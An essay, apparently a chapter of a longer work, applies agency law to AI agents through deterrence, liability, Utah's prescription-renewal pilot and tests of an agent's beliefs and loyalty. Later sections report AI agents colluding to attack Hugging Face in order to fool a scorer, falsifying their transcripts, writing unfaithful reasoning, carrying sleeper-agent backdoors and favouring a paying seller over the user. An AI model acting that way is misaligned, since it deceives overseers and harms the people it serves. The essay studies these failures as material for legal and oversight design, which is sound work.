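Employers rarely have time to approve every step an employee takes, and clients hire brokers and lawyers partly because they cannot judge the work themselves. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that an agent's fiduciary duty deals with this problem because it "replaces prior supervision with deterrence". They compared it to the law on bank robbery, which punishes robbers afterwards instead of having guards search everyone who enters a bank. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes both them and Robert Sitkoff, who calls deterrence the "functional core" of fiduciary obligation. In Sitkoff's account, the agent looks after the principal's interests to avoid liability later.

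In an invented example, a broker can make 5,000 dollars from a trade that the client did not authorise. There is a 10% chance that the client finds out and wins 20,000 dollars in damages, so the expected damages are 2,000 dollars. A broker who cared only about money would make the trade.

Now suppose the broker also holds a licence worth 400,000 dollars in future earnings, and the trade carries a 2% chance of losing it. That adds an expected cost of 8,000 dollars. The total is now 10,000 dollars, twice the gain, and the broker leaves the client's money alone. In general, the threat works if

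G < pD + qL

where G is the gain from overstepping, p is the chance of having to pay damages, D is the amount of the damages, q is the chance of losing the licence and L is what the licence is worth.

In this example, the threat of losing the licence deters the broker more than the threat of damages, even though the broker is five times as likely to pay damages. The licence matters even more if the broker is poor. Someone with savings of 3,000 dollars cannot pay 20,000, so the expected cost of damages falls to about 300 dollars. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. The threat of losing a licence worth 400,000 dollars still deters this broker, because a board can revoke it however little money the broker has.

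For an AI agent, D and L are both zero, and G is not money. If training has rewarded a model for finishing tasks, the nearest thing it has to a gain is a finished task, which it can achieve whether or not the step was authorised.

### Does the threat make doctors more careful?

The calculation assumes that people respond to legal threats roughly in proportion to how large those threats are. Medicine is a good place to test this, because damages can be large and researchers can compare times and places where the risk of a lawsuit differed.

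*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether a greater risk of malpractice liability was associated with better care. Most found no such association, which gives the deterrence argument little support.

One possible reason is that insured doctors pay little of D directly. Another is that doctors may not know how the risk of a lawsuit changes from one year or state to the next, so they can't respond to it. Many malpractice claims also concern unintended mistakes, such as a missed diagnosis, which the threat of a lawsuit affects less than it affects deliberate decisions.

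The studies mostly compare more liability with less, for example before and after a state capped the damages a jury could award. They are weak evidence of what would happen if doctors faced no liability at all, which is the position of an AI agent. The first bit of legal risk may make doctors much more careful, with anything beyond it adding little.

Medical boards can discipline doctors severely, but they seldom do. The consumer group Public Citizen regularly counts serious disciplinary actions and finds at most a few per thousand doctors a year. Repeated lawsuits don't usually end a career either. *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2019) found that most doctors with five or more paid claims kept practising.

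These figures do not give q, the chance that a doctor loses the licence over a particular overstep. That chance could be high for a surgeon who knowingly removes the wrong organ and close to zero for one who slightly extends an operation. The 2% in the illustration may well be too high for ordinary oversteps. Doctors probably have other reasons to stay within their patients' consent, such as training, conscience and what their colleagues would think of them.

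So the absence of D and L may matter less than Easterbrook and Fischel's argument suggests, at least for careless mistakes. But this doesn't show that AI agents are safe without them. If much of people's care comes from conscience and professional habits, a developer has to find substitutes for those too, which may be harder than finding a substitute for a fine.

### Why penalties do not reach software

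Kolt divides the usual ways of controlling an agent into incentives set before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards, and he doubts that any of them carries over well to AI agents. Incentives fail most clearly, because a company can pay its chief executive partly in shares so that the executive gains when the shareholders do, but shares don't motivate a language model. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt quotes, wrote in 2019 that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers set them to maximise. In their view, a legal penalty can deter a robot only if someone has written the cost of the penalty into its algorithm.

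Enforcement has the same difficulty. A principal can dismiss a human agent, a court can fine or imprison them, and other people can refuse to deal with someone with a bad reputation. But fines, prison and shame deter only someone who values money, freedom or the opinion of others. The principal can still switch the software off, but Kolt notes that this may be expensive if a business depends on it, and that some future systems might be able to resist.

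*Agents Aren't Agents* gives an example of how a person and a program can refuse the same request for different reasons. A homeowner tells an estate agent to describe a house with a crack in it as well maintained, because the buyers won't notice until the sale has gone through. A human estate agent refuses after thinking about the state board that could revoke their licence, the buyers who could sue, and the insurer that may not cover fraud. A model without safety training writes the false description, while one with safety training refuses because the request breaks a rule against helping with fraud.

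The last of these refusals is as useful to the buyers as the human one, so good conduct doesn't always depend on fear of punishment. But the estate agent's fear covers any act that the board or a court might punish, including acts nobody has thought of yet, while a rule against fraud covers what the developer trained the model to recognise as fraud. Because initiatives are steps that nobody gave instructions about, a missing rule is likely to matter there.

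Developers could try to supply the missing terms by giving the software something to lose. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that this would create the problem that agency law exists to solve. A program that valued its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

Suppose the agent that handles the grant has its own account with 1,000 dollars in it, pays for its mistakes from that account, and has been trained to protect the balance. Paying the fee might cost it 400 dollars if the employer objects, while missing the deadline costs it nothing, so it lets the deadline pass. It also has a reason to hide any mistakes it makes. Doctors do something similar when they practise defensive medicine, ordering tests that the patient doesn't need because a test is a good defence in court.

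The developer could adjust the agent's rewards and penalties, for instance by penalising missed deadlines too. That might work for one known kind of decision, but the developer would have to set the right reward or penalty for every possible act and omission, and someone who could do that would hardly need the agent's guesses. Making a system value its freedom is worse, as Kolt points out, because it would then have a reason to resist being shut down, and shutdown is one of the principal's main protections.

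He also suspects that incentives address the wrong fault. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense knows what they want and does something else, so the problem is his motive. An AI customer service agent that gives out a wrong refund policy may lack competence because it received a question unlike those in its training. A fine doesn't improve competence unless it leads someone to improve the system. The distinction isn't sharp, since people are often incompetent too, and Kolt cites some evidence that AI systems can behave as if they were pursuing interests of their own. But it fits the malpractice studies, in which threats seem to have done little to improve the quality of care.

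Taking away a licence also stops the person from doing the same thing again, whether or not they feared losing it. This works at least as well on software as on people, because a withdrawn program cannot move to another state and start practising again. An authority that can withdraw a system from use therefore has some of the power of a medical board, even though the prospect of withdrawal does not influence the system.

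### Making developers and deployers pay

The obvious reply is that the people who build and run the software have money. If an AI agent's overstepping costs its developer enough, the developer will train it to overstep less. Lemley and Casey's condition that someone must build the cost of the penalty into the algorithm then describes how liability would work, rather than being an objection to it. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, whom Kolt cites in a footnote, add that companies that produce AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train the systems to take reputation into account.

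A second reply is that other legal persons raise a similar problem, as Lawrence Solum noted in 1992. A corporation cannot feel fear or go to prison. A fine changes what it does only because shareholders lose money and managers lose bonuses, and those people then change how the corporation works. Lawyers do not conclude that suing corporations is pointless.

Both replies are good answers to the claim that liability is useless for AI agents, but they don't restore what Easterbrook and Fischel described, because the person who feels the threat no longer decides whether to act. The broker in the illustration thinks about one trade and what they could lose by making it. A developer decides months beforehand how much to spend on reducing bad decisions overall, and nobody who could be punished is considering the fee at ten in the evening, when the agent either pays it or doesn't.

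Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent oversteps 10,000 times a year across all its users, each overstep does 20,000 dollars of harm, and one victim in ten finds out and recovers the money. The developer pays 20 million dollars a year, so it has good reason to spend several million on better training or on a confirmation screen before each payment. But the total harm is 200 million dollars, so the developer will spend less than the problem deserves. It will also stop once the next improvement costs more than the claims it would prevent, and the remaining oversteps will continue.

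Contracts can reduce the threat much further. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, providers often use their terms of service to cap damages, send disputes to private arbitration, and stop users from suing together. If the developer in the illustration caps its liability at a yearly subscription of 240 dollars, its bill falls from 20 million dollars to 240,000, which may be less than the cost of the confirmation screen. Courts can refuse to enforce the harshest terms, but a user would have to hire a lawyer to challenge them.

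Legislatures limit this kind of escape in licensed professions by imposing duties that a contract cannot remove. State law governs lawyers and estate agents, federal regulators also oversee financial advisers, and California requires talent agents to hold a licence and restricts how they share fees. Most of the work AI agents do, such as managing email or writing sales messages, has never needed a licence, so a human assistant who does it has no licence to lose. For the grant fee, the fair comparison is therefore between the software and an office worker, whose main fear is losing the job.

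*Agents Aren't Agents* also describes companies that respond to liability by becoming harder to sue. They can discard logs, keep internal records apart, or divide a system among several firms and countries. Several companies usually contribute to one agent anyway. One trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application around it, so a user who wants damages has to show which of them caused the mistake. A provider may also ask the user to approve what the agent has already done. In agency law, that approval would look like ratification, which would make the user responsible even for a payment they learned of only when asked to approve it.

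Some scholars would treat providers like employers, who are liable for what their employees do in the course of their work but usually not for what they do for their own purposes. Courts distinguish the two partly by asking whose purposes the employee was serving. *Agents Aren't Agents* rejects the comparison because software doesn't get drunk or run private errands. If an AI agent has no purposes of its own, none of its errors falls outside its work, and the provider should be liable for all of them. This seems right for an ordinary misjudgment, but less obviously so where the user has changed the agent's instructions or given it access to accounts the provider never knew about.

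### Where the law puts the loss now

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay him back because its policy did not allow such claims after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

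The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. That is ordinary negligence, so the tribunal did not need agency law to reach this result. The chatbot had only given information. The case would have been harder if the chatbot had issued the refund unasked and the airline had wanted the money back.

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. Liability is therefore not automatic, and a developer may still win if its AI agent oversteps in a way the developer could not reasonably have predicted.

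The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link.

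Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. Companies cannot claim, and it does not cover purely financial losses. An employer whose agent wasted 400 dollars on a fee would therefore have to rely on its contract with the provider. Much of what an AI agent can do wrong in an office causes only financial loss, so the directive, though the strictest of these rules, is of little use to the typical principal.

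All three put the loss on a company rather than the software. They also take effect only after someone is harmed and sues. A professional licence applies earlier, because nobody may practise without one. Utah has been trying out something similar for software that renews prescriptions.

### Utah's trial of software that renews prescriptions

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with the power to suspend particular rules for companies testing AI products under supervision. The office signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025 and announced the pilot the following January. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and keeps the word "draft" in its heading, although the parties had signed it. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*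 (2026) reports that state and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of drugs at 192. The list in the agreement ranges from vitamin C to apixaban, a blood thinner, and excludes controlled substances.

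A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

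The agreement sets out three stages of review:

| Stage | Cases covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Junior doctors gain independence in a similar way. A senior colleague first countersigns everything, then reviews the notes afterwards, and finally checks only a sample. But the numbers are small for a product that may eventually serve a whole state. If physicians found no serious error in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.24%, or up to 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. A junior doctor's first 250 patients would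 provide no stronger evidence, but one doctor will never treat 100,000 patients in a year.

Doctors also have to pass examinations that other people set and mark. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system matched the clinician's main diagnosis in 81% of cases and treatment plan in 99.2%. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, which did not test renewals.

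In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that the pilot was still in its first stage and that a licensed physician approved every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

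The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents about three months after launch. Where the system and the physicians disagreed, reviewers rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits. The first stage matters because of these disagreements, since in the later stages a renewal that a physician would have refused could reach the pharmacy before any physician saw it.

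### Who stands to lose in Utah

The pilot looks like a licence but removes part of the threat a licence normally carries. Each prescription must name a prescriber. Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not discipline a clinician who relied on the system only as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. In the terms of the earlier illustration, the state has set that clinician's L to zero. The waiver does not clearly protect a physician who reviews a renewal and approves a bad one, because that physician did more than serve as the named prescriber.

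The waiver is reasonable because few doctors would put their names to thousands of decisions they had not made if any one of them could end their careers, and punishing doctors would not improve the software. But a patient who sees a doctor's name on the label may assume that the doctor has something at stake.

Doctronic does have something at stake, because the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its protection from enforcement. The company must also report complaints, harmful outcomes, and how often physicians agreed with the system. The agreement is close to a licence that a board can revoke, except that it belongs to the company, whose managers can respond to the threat of losing it by changing the software. That threat is probably stronger than q was for the broker, because the office receives monthly figures and doesn't have to wait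 for a patient to complain.

Damages are less certain. The agreement leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, but it doesn't settle whether the company owes them what a doctor would owe. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who led the malpractice review, explains in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled this either, mostly because nobody has brought them the question.

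Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system. Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the policy is meant to hold the system to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but does not list insurance among its obligations. A policy would make an injured patient more likely to be paid. Its effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium rises with the error rate, the company has a reason to reduce errors. If the premium is flat, the policy mainly shields the company from the cost of errors.

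Under a 2025 draft of California's SB 813, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. A licensed doctor, by contrast, can still be sued for negligence, and the medical board can revoke the licence as well. Replacing some liability with a certificate makes sense only if the certifiers are better than courts at spotting dangerous systems. They might not be, particularly if developers could choose and pay their own certifier.

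Meanwhile, Utah's programme is growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large local health systems have signed on. Mello has warned of this kind of growth, in which officials approve one limited use and soon have far more medical AI than they planned.

For AI agents in general, the most important feature of the Doctronic pilot is how little initiative the system may take. If the database shows that a patient's doctor recently changed the dose, a human doctor might work out which dose is current, correct the prescription and tell the patient. Doctronic's system has to pass the case to a physician. It may not change a dose, or start or stop a drug, however likely it is that the patient and the doctor would approve. A medical licence lets a doctor use judgment when something unexpected turns up,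 but Utah has so far permitted the software to handle only routine cases.

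## Judging an AI agent's motives and beliefs

Utah has avoided the problem of judgment by giving its prescription software almost no discretion. A principal who wants more from an AI agent has to let it act on a view of what the principal would want. Under implied authority, the agent must actually believe that the principal wants the act, and the belief must be reasonable. A court can test reasonableness by asking what someone with the same information could sensibly have concluded, but to test actual belief it has to find out what this particular agent thought.

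An agent can meet one of the two conditions without the other. Suppose the assistant who paid the 400-dollar grant fee thought the employer would rather drop the application, but paid because a finished application would look good in next week's performance review. Every email in the office indicated that the employer wanted the fee paid, so a reasonable assistant would have believed it. This assistant didn't and therefore had no actual authority, even though the employer was pleased. Another assistant might sincerely believe that the employer wants a 6,000-dollar software subscription because the employer once praised the product over lunch. That belief is unreasonable, so it gives no authority either.

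Courts seldom see the first kind of case, because a pleased employer doesn't sue. The assistant's real belief matters more to an employer deciding whether to let the assistant keep using the company card for another year than to a court, because an assistant who pays without regard to the employer's wishes will eventually pay for something the employer objects to.

### How courts work out what a person believed

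Judges can't observe a person's beliefs, so they infer them. The person can testify under oath, and the other side's lawyer can look for contradictions. Documents help, especially those written before anyone expected a dispute, such as a message to a colleague that reads "she'll be furious if we miss this, paying now". Judges also ask who gained from the act and how the agent behaved afterwards. An assistant probably expects approval if they leave the receipt on the employer's desk, but probably not if they delete the confirmation email.

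Circumstances can outweigh what a person claims, as they did for the fur merchants in Prager v. Blatspiel.

Agency law also makes agents supply some of the evidence. Under section 8.11 of the *Restatement*, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, the principal would want. Kolt explains that agents must also disclose their own breaches and prove that they disclosed enough. He thinks AI agents should plausibly have a similar duty, but sees no clear way to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know".

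An AI agent's own testimony is the weakest evidence of why it acted. A model asked why it paid the fee will give a fluent answer, but it composes that answer afterwards from the text in front of it, and the answer may not reflect what caused the payment. If the employer asks ten times, the model may give several different reasons, and it risks no penalty for perjury. Self-interest is not much better evidence, because a trained tendency to finish tasks would be present in both honest and reckless payments.

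Older legal writing mostly avoided the question of belief. In 2006 Deborah DeMott, the law professor who wrote the *Restatement* for the American Law Institute, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, none of which have beliefs to judge. Kolt considers this kind of description out of date because current systems can withhold information strategically and flatter their users.

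A court can ask whether the payment depended on evidence about the employer's wishes without settling whether a model has beliefs in the way a person does. If the agent would still have paid after reading a message that the grant had been cancelled, a belief about the employer's wishes doesn't explain the payment. The available evidence is the record of what the agent did and, for many models, the reasoning it wrote before acting.

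### Whether written reasoning shows why a model acted

Many models now work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the agent wrote "she approved two similar fees in May, so this one is fine" just before it paid, that line looks like the same kind of evidence as the assistant's message at 10:05. It could even be better evidence, because the text is part of the process that led to the payment. However, the text is not guaranteed to mention what actually made the agent decide to pay.

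In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what caused its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so an honest account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

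In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to take the hint on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six training setups, they acknowledged doing so in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead.

So in the grant case, an old instruction in the agent's memory could lead it to make the payment, even though it cites the deadline in its written reasoning. A court that relied on that reasoning would attribute the payment to a belief that played no part in it.

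The experiment is a hard test for written reasoning, though. A model doesn't need to write down a hint to follow it on a quiz question, because it has nothing to work out, but a plan that takes hours and many steps is difficult to carry out without writing some of it down. Both models are also old. An incident in July 2026 provides more recent evidence from much longer tasks.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face attack

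OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises marked by an automated scorer. Each agent was supposed to work alone and solve its exercise by one specified route. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this route is impossible for 30–40% of the exercises, although nobody intended this.

Three investigators from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents did next and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were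 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the lowest overstepping rate on AuthorizationBench.

METR concluded that the agents' break-in "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their exercises were impossible, and the group had found another way to produce the required answers. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to defeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the investigation, gave the more obvious explanation, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

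The break-in fits both explanations, but the investigators could tell them apart because they had the agents' messages and written reasoning. The difference matters because better protection for the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

METR found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. An agent that recognises an act as out of scope doesn't believe that its principal wants it, so it has no implied authority. A court would not need to ask what a reasonable agent would have thought. At least one agent refused. A passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* paraphrases its reasoning that the activity was malicious.

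OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and a researcher suggested to METR that this might explain why the agents took on work other agents assigned them. They may have been partly confused about whose instructions counted, and confusion calls for a different remedy from indifference to instructions. METR did not investigate this explanation because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

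### How sure METR could be

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Nobody could read them all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR found that these copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR noticed no lies from them but was not confident it would have caught one.

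In one case, an analyst described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. A second analyst, asked to look again, thought the first might have *overstated* the concern. It reasoned that the other agents had approved the act and that, as far as the acting agent knew, the owner of the affected project might have approved it too. This is the endorsement test at its loosest, since it excuses an unauthorised act because of a possible approval that nobody had looked for. A principal who asks one AI agent to judge whether another stayed within its authority should expect some answers like this.

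At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries that misreported what the agent did. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

Surprisingly, the agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, even though they hid their actions elsewhere. METR isn't sure why. It suggests that, because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, the agents may have learned that scorers ignore that reasoning.

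If that is the reason, the candour depends on how companies treat the reasoning. A developer has a motive to train its models to write more acceptable reasoning if it expects customers or courts to use that reasoning against it. The models might not behave any better, and investigators would lose their best evidence. There are already signs of decline. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

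OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The LessWrong commenter objected to such terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US board that investigates air crashes.

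The finding that the agents knew they were out of scope seems fairly secure, because they discussed the limits of their task at length. Their main motive is less certain, since METR had to infer it from summaries by unreliable analysts. An employer with an ordinary office agent has much less evidence than METR had, and will often see none of the agent's raw reasoning.

### An AI agent with two masters

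An agent can know exactly what its principal wants and still do something else for another party's benefit. In Riedl and Desai's example, a shopping agent pays $450 instead of $425 because its company has a deal with a seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

The duty of loyalty bars human agents from taking a benefit from the principal's transaction, acting for the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else. Because of this duty, the principal doesn't have to write "don't take a commission" into every instruction.

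An AI agent's conflict of interest can start in the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's messages. Riedl and Desai cite OpenAI's specification of February 2025, which ranked the deploying platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. A shopping agent that follows that order will obey a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers, even at the user's expense.

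Riedl and Desai also describe a version in which nobody has made a deal. A user wants a phonograph for under $500, and two sellers offer the same one at different prices. The agent picks the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches values the agent acquired in training. The user overpays for a cause they may not share. Riedl and Desai think it is unresolved whether the company that trained or deployed the agent would be liable.

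A mistake could have the same result, for example if the agent misread a web page and missed the cheaper offer. The user's card statement would be the same in all three cases, but other evidence would differ. A hidden deal leaves a written instruction, which a court could order the company to produce. That may be better evidence than anyone gets of a human agent's secret commission. A misread page may show up in the log. Values acquired in training are harder to trace, because there is no written instruction to favour that seller, and perhaps nobody intended the agent to.

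Kolt suggests presuming that an AI agent has been disloyal unless it can explain how its action served the user. But the agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, for the reasons Chen, Benton and colleagues found. The presumption would work better if the provider had to rebut it with documents and data.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a way to detect divided loyalty without relying on explanations. Organisations that make decisions with algorithms often resist disclosure by arguing that people would game the system or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations can use these reasons to hide decisions that serve themselves instead of the public. They would look at the pattern of errors. If the mistakes fall mostly on one type of outcome, or if results differ sharply between social groups, they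 want the law to presume that the organisation must disclose more unless it shows otherwise.

Their proposal concerns the public interest, but the method also suits the shopping agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent makes 1,000 purchases where two sellers offer the same item. One seller is always the platform's partner, and it is the more expensive one half the time. The agent overpays 60 times. If these were honest mistakes, the partner should have received the money in about 30 of them. If it received the money in 55, chance is a very poor explanation. This result can't show whether an instruction or the training caused the bias, but it would justify demanding to see the system prompt. A shopper couldn't detect the bias from one purchase, so the test needs someone who can see many customers' records.

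### Leaving belief out of the test

Courts could also stop asking what an AI agent believed, as the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by using software that has none. Ayres and Balkin therefore want courts either to ascribe intentions to AI agents or to judge their conduct by an objective standard, and to hold the people and companies behind the software responsible. In a passage that Kolt quotes, they say nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

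This has a precedent in negligence law, which judges people by what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they were thinking. The tribunal in the Air Canada case asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care and did not need to ask what its chatbot believed. For the grant fee, a court would drop the first condition of implied authority and keep the second, asking whether an agent with these instructions and records could reasonably have concluded that the employer wanted the fee paid.

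Courts would have to decide what a reasonable AI agent is. The *Restatement* requires the care that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, and more from an agent with special skills. Kolt infers that software built for a particular field would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. A human assistant could not be expected to search ten years of email at ten in the evening, but software might do so in minutes, so a court might well blame the software for missing a refusal that it would forgive a person for missing. Kolt also doubts that liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when AI agents are so hard to predict.

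These problems seem manageable, and courts have adapted the reasonable person standard to new activities before. An objective standard can settle who pays after something goes wrong, but it is much less useful to a principal choosing which agent to trust with discretion.

Suppose two AI agents both paid the grant fee last month, the first because the files showed that the employer wanted the application submitted, and the second because it pays whenever a payment will finish a task. A court would find both payments reasonable, because the files supported them. Next month the employer tells a colleague, in a message both agents can read, that another grant is no longer worth pursuing. The first agent lets the deadline pass, and the second pays again. A court can then hold someone liable for the second agent's payment, but the employer needed to know how the agents differed before giving them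 the card.

### Testing what an AI agent responds to

AI agents are in some ways easier to investigate than people. Kolt points out that developers know how they built an agent and what data they trained it on, can make it record its activity automatically, and can read its intermediate reasoning. Researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that nobody could run on an employee.

The most useful experiment for the two agents above is to rerun the task with one fact changed, which goes beyond the methods Kolt lists. A tester could set up a copy of the employer's mailbox and a dummy card, then run each agent 200 times on the grant task and another 200 times with a message in the mailbox cancelling the application. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first agent pays in 180 of the ordinary runs and 5 of the cancelled ones, while the second pays in 185 and 170. The first agent's payments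 would clearly depend on evidence of what the employer wants, and the second's mostly would not. This comparison tests something close to the belief requirement without relying on what the agents write about themselves. A tester couldn't run the same experiment on a human assistant, who would remember the earlier attempts.

An agent may still behave differently in a test than in real use. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), one of the experiments Kolt cites, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who set every run in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary models don't usually have a planted trigger, but a model that picks up signs of a test could mislead a tester in the same way.

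Outsiders may be unable to test an agent at all. Kolt calls AI agents black boxes because researchers understand the underlying models poorly and people outside the leading companies have little information about them. His evidence for the first point comes from studies of very small models in 2022 and 2023, and research has advanced since. The second point was still true in August 2026. METR could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The investigators had the transcripts but couldn't change a fact and see how the model responded.

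The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, including the "motives" involved and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigations. Such reports would help a principal choose an agent, but they would mostly cover dramatic failures and rarely problems as small as a 400-dollar fee.

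Reruns are more useful to an employer than to a court. A court wants to know why the agent paid on one particular night, but 400 reruns can only show how often it pays in similar circumstances. An employer needs that frequency to decide how much discretion to allow the agent. A small company could estimate it roughly by giving the agent twenty old tasks, hiding a refusal in the files for half of them, and counting how often the agent goes ahead anyway. It would have to repeat the test whenever the provider replaced the model.

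## Scale, speed and repeated errors

A company can learn how its agent behaves from twenty old tasks, but the provider may be running the same model for 10,000 companies on the same evening. Agency law and the emergency exception developed around people who act for one principal or patient at a time. At that pace, somebody can usually notice a bad decision before many more follow.

### When silence counts as approval

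An agent's authority can grow because the principal fails to object. Under the first *Restatement of Agency*, acquiescence in a series of acts "indicates authorization to perform similar acts in the future". The Arkansas Supreme Court quoted this rule in *Central Surety & Insurance v. O. & S. Wholesale Co* (1937), where a wholesaler argued that a man named Holman could issue temporary insurance cover because he had done so for ten years with the general agent's consent. The court accepted the rule but rejected the wholesaler's reading of Holman's testimony. In *Brientnall v. Peters*, a Pennsylvania court explained that when a principal approves a series of acts, the agent may reasonably infer authority for others of the same kind.

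If an assistant pays three small fees with the company card, and the employer sees the statements and says nothing, the assistant can reasonably infer permission to pay similar fees. That inference depends on the employer having had time to see each payment and object. An AI agent could pay forty fees in one hour while the employer is asleep. By the fortieth, its log would show thirty-nine payments without an objection, but the employer would have had no chance to object to any of them.

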